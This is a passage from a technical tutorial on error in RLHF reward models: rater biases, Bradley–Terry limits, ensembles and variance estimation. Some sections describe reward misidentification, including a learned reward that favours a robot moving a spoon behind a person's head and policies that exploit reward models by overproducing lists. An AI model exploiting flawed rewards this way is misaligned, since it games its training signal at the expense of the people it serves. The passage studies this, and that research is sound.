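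The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs overall. The rate was over 50 percent for jargon and vagueness but only about 15 percent for lists. Since the models chose the list 89.5 percent of the time, the human majority must have chosen it on roughly three quarters of pairs or more. A developer who thinks chatbots overuse lists would therefore find little evidence of the problem in human labels.

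The researchers looked for the origin of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one response contained a list, the label favoured it 65.5 percent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. On the constructed pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices was +0.36, against −0.12 for people's choices. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences. This understates the difference, because the models tended to choose responses with the added features, while people had a slight tendency to choose against them.

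The 89.5 percent figure is weaker evidence of over-reliance on lists than it looks. If two responses differed only in that one used a list, a model that had learned a preference probability of exactly 0.655 for lists would score the list slightly higher and choose it 100 percent of the time. The results for jargon and vagueness are more convincing because there the models and the people often chose opposite responses.

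Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on questions with known answers, so they didn't need human judges. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer was the hedged one. The test can't show whether raters rewarded confidence or the models learned that hedged answers in the training data were usually worse.

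### Controls for length and style, and help for raters

Chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than rejected ones, so developers try to control length more often than any other feature, and they can easily overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths questions, pairing a wrong answer of about 184 words with either a correct answer of about 171 words or a wordier version of the correct answer, at about 477. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy.

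Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. Suppose length and confident tone each equal a response's true quality plus independent noise, where quality and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of quality gives each cue a weight of 1/3. If the developer makes the model ignore length, the best weight on confident tone rises to 1/2. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this effect and names flattery and expressed confidence as the features most likely to take over from length. Rubrics don't avoid the problem. In work the paper cites, 90.2 percent of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, and longer responses to a prompt tended to satisfy more of them.

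Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal state. They average the last hidden state over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $v$ that represents wordiness. Before the scoring head reads a hidden state $h$, they remove its component along that direction:

$$h' = h-(v^\top h)\,v.$$

This reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly for flattery and for preferences for particular language models' writing styles, which no single direction captured well. It also removes any useful information that lies along the same direction as the bias.

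Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with more of the feature is always labelled worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between how often models and people chose that version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. These labels help only where people dislike the feature. Most of the raters preferred lists, so labelling lists as worse would push the model away from the raters' preferences, which is useful only if the developer has decided that the raters are wrong.

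None of these controls helps when raters can't see a mistake. To catch it, they need more time, better tools or an AI assistant that points out possible errors. In the example of the fluent wrong answer, if an assistant cut the share of raters who miss the mistake from 60 to 30 percent, the correct answer's share of labels would rise from 32 to 56 percent. The majority would then be right, and further labels would strengthen the correct preference. But an assistant that consistently missed certain errors itself would replace one shared error with another. Using AI systems as raters carries the same risk. The AI judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the flattering response 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

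### Preferences that no single reward can represent

Even careful raters can have preferences that Bradley–Terry can't fit. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single reward can score A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.50 for every pair. The squared bias is (0.667 − 0.5)² = 0.028 on each pair, however many labels the developer collects. A model that takes both responses as input and outputs a probability can fit the cycle, but it doesn't give each response a score, and a cycle has no best response for best-of-n to return.

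Opposed tastes cause trouble without any cycle. Suppose response A contains a joke, B is the same answer without it, and C is B with clumsier wording. Sixty percent of raters like the joke and always choose A. The other 40 percent dislike it and always choose the alternative. Both groups choose B over C 95 percent of the time. With unlimited labels spread evenly over the three pairs, the fit is:

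| Pair | Share of raters | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| B over C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Every prediction is off by about 16 percentage points, and B scores 0.22 higher than A even though most raters prefer A. If the data contained only the comparison between A and B, A would score 0.41 higher. Adding C, the clumsy answer, reverses the order because B beats C far more often than A does. The scores follow the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate, and B wins an average of 67.5 percent of its comparisons while A wins 60 percent.

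Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's inputs, such as whether the rater likes jokes. They prove that Bradley–Terry still ranks responses by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably behaved distribution for each response. The joke example doesn't meet this condition because opinions vary much more about A than about B.

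Suppose the joke gives 2 units of utility to the raters who like it and takes 1 unit from the others. On average, A is then better than B by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. A ranks higher by both majority preference and average utility, yet the fitted reward ranks B higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. If the joke instead takes 10 units from the second group, the average difference becomes −2.8 and B is the better response. But every label stays the same, since a comparison records only which response a rater prefers. By the same logic, Siththaranjan and colleagues' most general result is that no algorithm given only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data.

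They also point out that raters can gain by misreporting. If everyone who likes the joke falsely chose C over B, B would win only 39 percent of its comparisons and A would come first. Those labels would be perfectly consistent, so a check for noisy raters wouldn't detect the misreporting.

If the developer knows each rater's group, training a separate reward model for each group removes this bias. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for cases where the group is unknown. The method predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, either as a mean and a spread or as probabilities for a fixed set of values. This distribution is meant to represent disagreement that would remain with unlimited data, rather than uncertainty from having too little data.

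One test of the method used HH-RLHF, where raters judged helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other. The main measure was how often a reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Helpfulness accuracy is agreement with raters on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
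|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed values, scored by its mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, scored by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by a value near the bottom of its learned distribution, which penalises responses that do badly on one of the two criteria. Scoring by the mean gave a worse result than the ordinary model, so learning a distribution did not help by itself. Scoring by a low value would also penalise the joke, even if most people enjoyed it.

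For models that predict a mean and a spread, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop as a sign that a dataset mixes different criteria.

### Why the mean and the spread need anchors

A reward model that predicts both a mean $r$ and a spread $s$ for each response usually assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the preference probability is

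$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

This model can nearly fit the joke example. If A's spread is 50 times that of B and C, the model's predictions come within one percentage point of the raters' preferences, and A has the highest mean. The model can't fit the cycle, because under it the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

However, comparisons alone don't determine the mean and the spread. For the admissions pair, means of 0.74 and 0 with spreads of 1 give a probability of 0.70, and so do means of 2.97 and 0 with spreads of 4. Any model trained on comparisons has a free constant, and this one also has a free scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, that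 number can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a large predicted spread on one prompt needn't mean that raters disagree more there. The problem is worse with only two responses per prompt, because a single probability has to determine four unknowns.

The paper adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its utility is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. These could correspond to "acceptable" and "good". Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the probability of a yes for each threshold. Then

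$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

In both versions of the admissions pair, response A is above a threshold at 0 with probability 0.77, so that threshold alone can't distinguish them. Adding a second threshold at 1 can, because A is above it with probability 0.40 if its mean is 0.74 and its spread is 1, but 0.69 if its mean is 2.97 and its spread is 4.

The proof assumes that the yes-or-no labels vary in the same way as raters' opinions, but the experiments produced the labels by comparing a single score from another reward model or an AI judge with the two thresholds. These labels carry no direct information about how much people disagree, and the predicted spread may partly reflect how hard the score is to predict. Asking several people whether each response is acceptable or good would be closer to the theory.

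Accuracy improved in most comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter base model trained on HelpSteer3, the best version with anchors scored 83.8 percent on RewardBench, against 79.4 percent for plain Bradley–Terry and 78.7 percent for a mean-and-spread model without anchors. But after training on MultiPref, the same version with anchors scored 58.2 percent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, against 59.3 percent for plain Bradley–Terry. The baselines don't include a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same external scores, so some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model rather than from fixing the scale.

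Other preference models describe the rater instead of the response. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference by a reliability factor that depends on the rater's background. A factor near zero makes the rater's choices nearly random, and a negative factor reverses the rater's preferences. This suits differences in care or expertise, but not in taste. In the joke example, a negative factor for the second group would correctly predict that they prefer B to A but wrongly predict that they prefer C to B.

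The factor also has an identification problem, because reversing the signs of both the reward and every rater's factor gives the same predictions. Liu and colleagues avoid this by fixing part of the factor in advance. If two groups had exactly opposite tastes, that choice would determine which group's taste became the reward and which group the model treated as unreliable.

### Raters who judge decisions or expectations

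The formula can also be wrong about what raters are judging. When raters compare short clips of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a robot moving, developers usually assume that the raters add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car driving towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car that avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

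Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes don't. In a grid-world task, regret also predicted people's choices better than summed reward did and led to better policies. The two models of preference coincide if the clips being compared start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet those conditions if the conversation stops there, so the distinction matters more for robots, long agent tasks and conversations that continue.

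Raters may also take into account what they think the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. A rater who overestimates the car will prefer the cliff road, and more labels from equally optimistic raters won't change that. In their human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. This suggests that giving raters accurate information about the system before they label could be a simple remedy.

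### Features that predict preference without causing it

A network can learn the wrong reward from accurate labels if a misleading feature is correlated with the right one throughout the training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in three simulated robot tasks with known rewards. They trained small networks on 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward, then trained a policy on each learned reward.

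| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so poor policy training didn't cause the failures. In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed difference in position also meant a smaller distance. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head scored even better than feeding the person. The two measures agree in ordinary comparisons, and test error was almost zero.

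The size of the bias therefore depends on which pairs a developer averages over, because it is small on comparisons like the training data and large on the behaviour that the learned reward favours. Clips from behind the head would separate the two measures, whereas more clips of spoons approaching from the front would only make the network more confident.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the correct reward also needs. Hiding relevant inputs did serious damage. Success at feeding fell from 97.3 percent to 4.0 percent when the reward model couldn't observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the robot didn't need this information to do the task, but the reward model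 needed it to learn what raters wanted.

Label noise made the confusion worse. With some kinds of noise, the reward models were at least as accurate on new comparisons as they were without noise, but the policies trained with them performed far worse. Random errors that would average out on familiar comparisons can still make it harder for a network to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. The experiments used small networks in simulators, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but a language reward model can learn to reward length and confident tone in the same way.

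### Capacity, regularisation and the base model

A model can also be too weak to learn the right feature. Suppose each pair of maths answers has one confident answer and one hesitant one. In half the pairs the confident answer is right, and 90 percent of careful raters prefer it. In the other half it is wrong, and 20 percent prefer it. A reward model that can't check the maths predicts a 0.55 probability that a rater prefers the confident answer in every pair. It is off by 0.35 each time, a squared bias of about 0.12 that even unlimited labels won't reduce. This is bias and not label noise, because the information the model lacks is in the text.

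Regularisation deliberately adds bias to reduce variance. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of $0.05\,d^2$ to the average log loss, where $d$ is the reward difference. With unlimited labels, the model then predicts 0.64 for a pair whose true preference probability is 0.70, and 0.81 for a pair at 0.95. Large reward differences shrink the most, as they do with random flips. The bias fades only if the developer weakens the penalty as the data grow. Early stopping has a similar effect, because score differences start near zero and training may end before the model has learned rarer features. Developers usually choose the stopping point by the loss on held-out labels from the same raters, so they can't detect mistakes the raters share. Tien and colleagues used both early stopping and a penalty on large weights, and their networks still learned the wrong rewards.

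Some regularisation seems to help on unfamiliar data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, observe that Bradley–Terry training keeps widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses, partly by making some hidden states much larger than others. They identify this as the main reason their reward models did worse on new prompts and on responses from new language models. They add a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero, which raised accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5 percent for reward models with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy alone can't show whether the penalty reduced bias, variance or both.

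A larger base model should help when the bias comes from limited ability, such as being unable to check the maths, if the raters checked it themselves. If they didn't, a more capable model may reproduce their mistakes more exactly. The evidence doesn't support relying on size alone. Tien and colleagues found that larger networks did not reliably lead to better policies. Of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, three shared a training pipeline, one with 0.6 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. All three preferred confident wrong answers to hedged ones.

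Changing the base model can also change the values a reward model's scores favor. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring words expressed systematically different values in the two families, and the base models' word probabilities showed the same pattern. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained new reward models on both bases while controlling the source and amount of preference data. A developer who always starts from the same base model gets the same inherited preferences in every run.

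### Whether "bias" needs an agreed target

One can reasonably object that calling a reward model biased assumes we already know the right answer. In the joke example, majority vote puts A first, Borda count puts B first, and the ranking by average benefit depends on how much the joke bothers the people who dislike it. Treating one of these rankings as the truth and the others as error makes a choice about whose preferences matter look like a statistical fact.

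A developer who reports bias can say which target they measured it against. This makes the claim precise but doesn't justify the choice of target. But many of the errors in this section don't depend on a disputed choice. Raters who miss a factual mistake would usually change their label if someone pointed it out. Hardly anyone would defend preferring a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. And a network that prefers jargon when its raters don't is biased relative to those raters, whatever one thinks of their taste.

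The objection is strongest when informed people want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving less weight to strong preferences can be good or bad. It hurts the low-income students in the admissions example but also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. Even if everyone accepted average benefit as the target, comparisons alone wouldn't show how strongly each group feels. A developer could ask raters directly, but would still have to decide how to compare different people's answers. Separate rewards for each group avoid that decision only when the user's group is known.

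## Variance between reward models trained the same way

Variance, unlike bias, is error that changes when a developer trains the reward model again. Five things can differ between runs: the sample of preference pairs, the labels on them, the order of the training data, the starting weights of the scoring head, and the pretraining run that produced the base model. The main experiments have changed only the last three. A formula gives the variance due to the pairs and their labels when the reward model is a linear head on a frozen language model.

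### Variance from the pairs and their labels

A response's features are the numbers in the language model's last hidden state. In this section, $x$ denotes the feature difference between the two responses in a pair, rather than the prompt, and $\theta$ denotes the head's weights. The reward difference is then $\theta^\top x$.

At the true weights, one label pushes $\theta$ by $(y-p)x$. This push averages zero over labels, and its covariance is $p(1-p)xx^\top$. Adding these up over all training pairs gives a matrix $S$. The curvature of the summed log loss is also $S$, so a total push of $g$ moves the best-fitting weights by about $S^{-1}g$. The covariance of the fitted weights is therefore $S^{-1}SS^{-1}$, or

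$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\approx S^{-1}=\Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

For a new pair with feature difference $x$, the variance of the predicted reward difference is $x^\top S^{-1}x$. Doubling the number of training pairs without changing the mix doubles $S$ and halves this variance. The variance is large if few training pairs differ in the way the new pair does.

Suppose only two features matter. Citing a source adds 0.60 to a response's reward, and giving a worked example adds 0.25. In 9,900 of 10,000 training pairs, one response has both features and the other has neither. In 50 pairs, the responses differ only in whether they cite a source, and in the other 50, only in whether they give an example. For a new pair of the common type, the true reward difference is 0.85, and the predicted difference has a standard deviation of 0.02 between training runs. When one response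 only cites a source and the other only gives an example, the true difference is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so about one run in five produces a model that ranks the worse response higher.

Another 9,900 pairs of the common type would halve the first variance and leave the second unchanged. A test on held-out pairs from the same mix wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the expected log loss on that test is only 0.0001 above the noise floor, by the $k/(2n)$ rule given earlier.

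Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of the formula, in which the model also learns each rater's reliability. Fixing every rater's reliability at 1 gives the version above, and learning it generally adds variance. In their simulations, with five parameters and 200 to 600 comparisons, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 94.8 to 95.8 percent of the time. A real scoring head has thousands of weights, so the formula is a rougher approximation there. The formula also treats the features as fixed and leaves out anything that a different base model would change.

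### Ten heads on one base model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much ten reward models disagree after training on the same data. The ten models are linear heads on one copy of Gemma 2B, a small open language model. They first trained the whole model with one head on about 50,000 preference pairs, then froze the base, added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same pairs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, by the same three researchers, describes an ensemble with the same base, data and training steps and reports the same lowest median of 3.81, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

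The table shows the variance across the ten heads on the four categories of RewardBench. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 20, so a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Category | Accepted response's score, median variance | Accepted minus rejected, mean variance | Accepted minus rejected, median variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
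| Safety | 5.14 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Only the variance of the difference between the two responses' scores affects the predicted preference, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. Such shifts can remain however long the heads are trained, because the log loss depends only on the feature difference $x$. If a feature has the same value for both responses in every training pair, its weight gets no gradient from the loss, and each head keeps its initial value for that weight.

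The two scores in a pair therefore tend to rise and fall together from head to head. If rejected responses vary as much as accepted ones, the mean variances imply a correlation of 0.72 for Chat and 0.99 for Reasoning. Liu and colleagues test whether one answer is better than another by adding the variances of the two scores, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers. But both scores come from the same estimated weights, so ignoring their correlation can badly misstate the variance of the difference. For Reasoning, adding the variances would give about 9.4 instead of 0.09. In the example with the source and the worked example, it would give half the true variance. Liu and colleagues also offer an upper bound for answers that aren't independent, which holds in both cases.

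If all ten heads score the accepted response 4 to 9 points higher than the rejected one, the variance of the difference is nonzero, but the heads rank the pair the same way. A nonzero variance therefore doesn't show that the heads disagree about which response is better, as Banerjee and colleagues suggest it does. The low variance for Reasoning also doesn't show that the heads are reliable there, because two nearly identical answers have a small feature difference, which makes both the reward difference and its variance small.

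The paper lists limited data among the causes of the disagreement, but this experiment can't test that, because every head trained on the same pairs, and in the same order, since they trained together. The heads differed only in their starting weights and in the extra training that the original head had already received. The training settings suggest that the starting weights mattered a great deal. The optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With a peak rate of 0.00001 that declines along a cosine curve, 2,060 steps can move a weight by only about 0.01, and common random starting values for a layer of this width are about 0.01 to 0.02. The log loss of a linear head has a single lowest point in the directions that the data covers, so longer training would probably have brought the ten heads' preferences closer together.

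### Twenty-five models from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, five from each of five pretraining runs. Comparing them can show what a different pretraining run changes. The pretraining seed determined both the initial weights and the sample of text. All 25 models learned from the same preference pairs.

On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Similar accuracy does not mean that the models agree on each pair, because they can be wrong on different pairs. Two models that are each right on 71.4 percent of pairs could prefer different responses on as many as 57 percent, if they were never wrong on the same pair.

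The models diverged on new responses. When a policy wrote two summaries of the same post, two models that shared a pretraining run preferred different summaries 14 percent of the time, and two models from different runs did so 22 percent of the time. With 16 summaries to choose from, these rates rose to 43 and 60 percent, partly because more of the summaries were nearly tied for best.

The models also scored the chosen summaries differently. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score by 2.21 points under the model used to pick them, 1.96 points under other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points under models from different runs. After reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses agreed less than before, especially with a weak penalty on drift and for models from different pretraining runs.

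These were T5 models with at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Newer models that share a base seem to disagree about as much. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a model, 15 to 19 percent of within-prompt pairs changed order, which is close to the 14 percent here. They didn't test the effect of the pretraining seed.

Bai and colleagues varied the preference pairs instead. They trained two reward models on separate parts of their data, tuned a policy with one and scored it with the other. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

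### How much averaging helps

Suppose an ensemble averages the predictions of $m$ models. Each prediction has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $m^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}.$$

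With $\sigma^2=1$, averaging four independent models would reduce the variance to 0.25. If $\rho=0.5$, averaging four models reduces it only to 0.625, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.5.

The correlation $\rho$ is the fraction of the variance that comes from what the ensemble's members have in common. In the earlier example with four models, the training sample accounted for 0.005625 of a total variance of 0.00625. Models trained on one sample with different seeds therefore have $\rho=0.9$, and averaging any number of them removes at most 10 percent of the variance.

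If a developer splits one dataset among five linear heads, each head trains on a fifth of the pairs and has five times the variance of a single head trained on all of them. Averaging the five heads only brings the variance back down to that of the single head.

The agreement rates in the 25-model study give a rough estimate of $\rho$ for models that share a pretraining run. If two models' score differences follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $c$, the models rank a pair the same way with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(c)/\pi$. For the largest summarisation models, agreement of 78.1 percent across pretraining runs implies $c=0.77$, and agreement of 85.9 percent within a run implies $c=0.90$. So about 0.23 of the variation in score differences depends on the seeds. Of this, 0.10 remains when models share a pretraining run, so pretraining accounts for the other 0.13. This gives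 $\rho=0.13/0.23$, or about 0.58 when calculated from the unrounded values.

According to the formula, an ensemble whose members share one pretraining run should remove a fraction $1-\rho$ of the variance that an equally large ensemble from different runs removes. If gains in quality are proportional to the variance removed, they should have the same ratio. The study's results can test this, because Eisenstein and colleagues compared five-member ensembles of both kinds in best-of-n, using a larger reward model as the judge.

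| Task and model size | Estimated $\rho$ within one pretraining run | Predicted ratio of gains | Actual ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 0.74 | 26% | 21% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.72 | 28% | 23% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.58 | 42% | 45% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.64 | 36% | 38% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.55 | 45% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.44 | 56% | 60% |

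The predictions are within about 5 points in all six cases, so shared pretraining seems to explain most of the difference between the two kinds of ensemble. But the judge was trained on the same preference data, so the gains don't reflect any error from the data itself.

The gains were modest in absolute terms. With the largest reward models and 64 summaries to choose from, the summary selected using a single model beat one from the original policy 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and to 90.0 percent with an ensemble whose members came from five different runs. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining runs reached 85.0 percent, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model, which has slightly fewer parameters than the five combined.

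### How models can agree and still be wrong

Averaging runs doesn't reduce bias. If every run learns from raters who miss the same mistake, as in the example of the fluent wrong answer, every run predicts about 0.32 for the correct response, and so does the ensemble.

Models can also share an error that is hard to find in the labels. In the helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8 percent of responses were lists, whether preferred or rejected. Yet when they trained a policy against each of the five reward models in an ensemble, three of the policies produced lists in roughly half of their outputs. The same happened when they trained against the ensemble's average score, even though its members came from different pretraining runs. For factual summaries, every member led to short outputs with few numbers, and ensembles brought little improvement.

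The researchers suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same way. A linear head with a penalty on large weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature's true weight is 0.5 and the developer adds $5\theta^2$ to the summed log loss. If the two responses differ in this feature in 400 training pairs, the learned weight averages about 0.45 across runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. With only 4 such pairs, the average falls to 0.04, but the standard deviation is still about 0.09. With no such pairs, every run gives a weight of zero, so the models agree perfectly.

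The penalty has replaced variance with bias, so close agreement between models can mean either that they had plenty of relevant data or that they had almost none.

### What each method averages over and what it costs

| Method | What it averages over | Training cost | Cost of scoring a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ models from different pretraining runs | Pretraining, head start, data order | $m$ pretraining runs and $m$ fine-tuning runs | $m$ models |
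| $m$ models from one pretraining run | Head start, data order | $m$ fine-tuning runs | $m$ models |
| Several heads on one base | Head start | One fine-tuning run and a short second stage | About one model |
| Weight averaging | Head start, data order | $m$ fine-tuning runs | One model |
| Bayesian last layer | Heads compatible with the labels | One fine-tuning run and one matrix | About one model |
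| $k$ verdicts from a generative judge | The judge's sampling of words | None beyond the judge | $k$ generations |

Several heads on one base need much less compute and storage than several full models. Using four graphics processors, Banerjee and colleagues trained the full model in 51 hours and the ten heads in another 7. Ten full models would have taken about 510 hours to train and needed 90 gigabytes of storage rather than 9. The saving comes from sharing the base, but this means that all the heads also share any error in the base's features, and averaging the heads can't reduce that error.

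Weight averaging combines the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one model. Eisenstein and colleagues cite work by Ramé and colleagues (2024) that uses it as a substitute for an ensemble that needs less compute. For linear heads on the same frozen base, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the scores. For fully fine-tuned networks, it only approximates that average, and it works best if the models have stayed close to a common starting point.

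Weight averaging generally fails for models from different pretraining runs, because units in the same position can detect different things. Suppose a tiny network has one unit that detects accuracy and adds to the score with weight +1, and another that detects rudeness and lowers the score with weight −1. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so both networks give identical scores. In the averaged network, each unit's weight on the score is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so every response scores zero. Weight averaging therefore can't reduce the part of the variance that comes from pretraining.

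A Bayesian last layer treats the head's weights as uncertain and computes how far they could vary while still fitting the labels. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the usual approximation to their covariance is $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a base with 2,048 features, this matrix has about 4.2 million entries, far fewer than the number of parameters in a second reward model.

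This method mainly measures variance. Averaging many heads drawn from the approximate distribution gives back the fitted head, so it doesn't make the reward more accurate. But the method does separate the two cases that the spread between trained models could not. In the penalty example, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.10 for the feature with 400 relevant pairs and 0.30 for the one with 4. It can only detect gaps in features that the base model represents. If the base model gives two responses the same hidden state, their feature difference is zero and so is the reported variance.

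A generative judge's verdicts also vary from sample to sample. Suppose the probability that the judge picks response A has a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.01 across training runs. A single verdict, coded 1 for A and 0 otherwise, then has a total variance of 0.21, of which 0.20 comes from sampling. Averaging 16 verdicts from the same trained judge reduces the total variance to 0.01 + 0.20/16, or about 0.023. More verdicts bring it closer to 0.01 but never below, because sampling the same judge again doesn't reduce the variance between training runs.

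Taking the majority of a biased judge's verdicts can be less accurate than using a single verdict. If each verdict is wrong with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong 68 percent of the time with 5 votes and 85 percent of the time with 25. Reporting the share of votes instead shows that the judge was divided.

More votes on the same prompt won't correct some of a judge's errors, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. When Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 to compare responses, they countered this preference by presenting each pair in both orders and sampling eight verdicts for each. Because each comparison required 16 generations, they used this judge only to evaluate their largest reward models.

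*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* describes prompts that ask a language model for the lowest and highest scores a diverse population might give a text, and uses the width of that range as the reward's variance. The width is an estimate of how much people disagree, which is closer to label noise than to variance between training runs. It can be large even if every training run would produce the same range.

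## Estimating the three parts from repeated labels, retraining and learning curves

A developer with one reward model and one label per test pair can measure the total error but can't split it into bias, variance and label noise. Extra labels on the same pairs show how much raters disagree, and extra training runs show how much the models disagree. Subtracting both from the total leaves the squared bias. Learning curves, which track test loss as the model or dataset grows, give rougher evidence about how much of the error further scaling can remove.

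### A procedure for the split

1. Set aside test pairs that resemble what the reward model will score in use, and remove every pair with the same prompts from the training data.
2. Collect at least two labels per pair from different raters, who come from the population that defines the target and don't see each other's answers. Rotate raters across pairs, so that the habits of a few people don't show up as bias.
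3. Train $k$ reward models with the same recipe, each on a fresh sample of preference pairs and with new random seeds.
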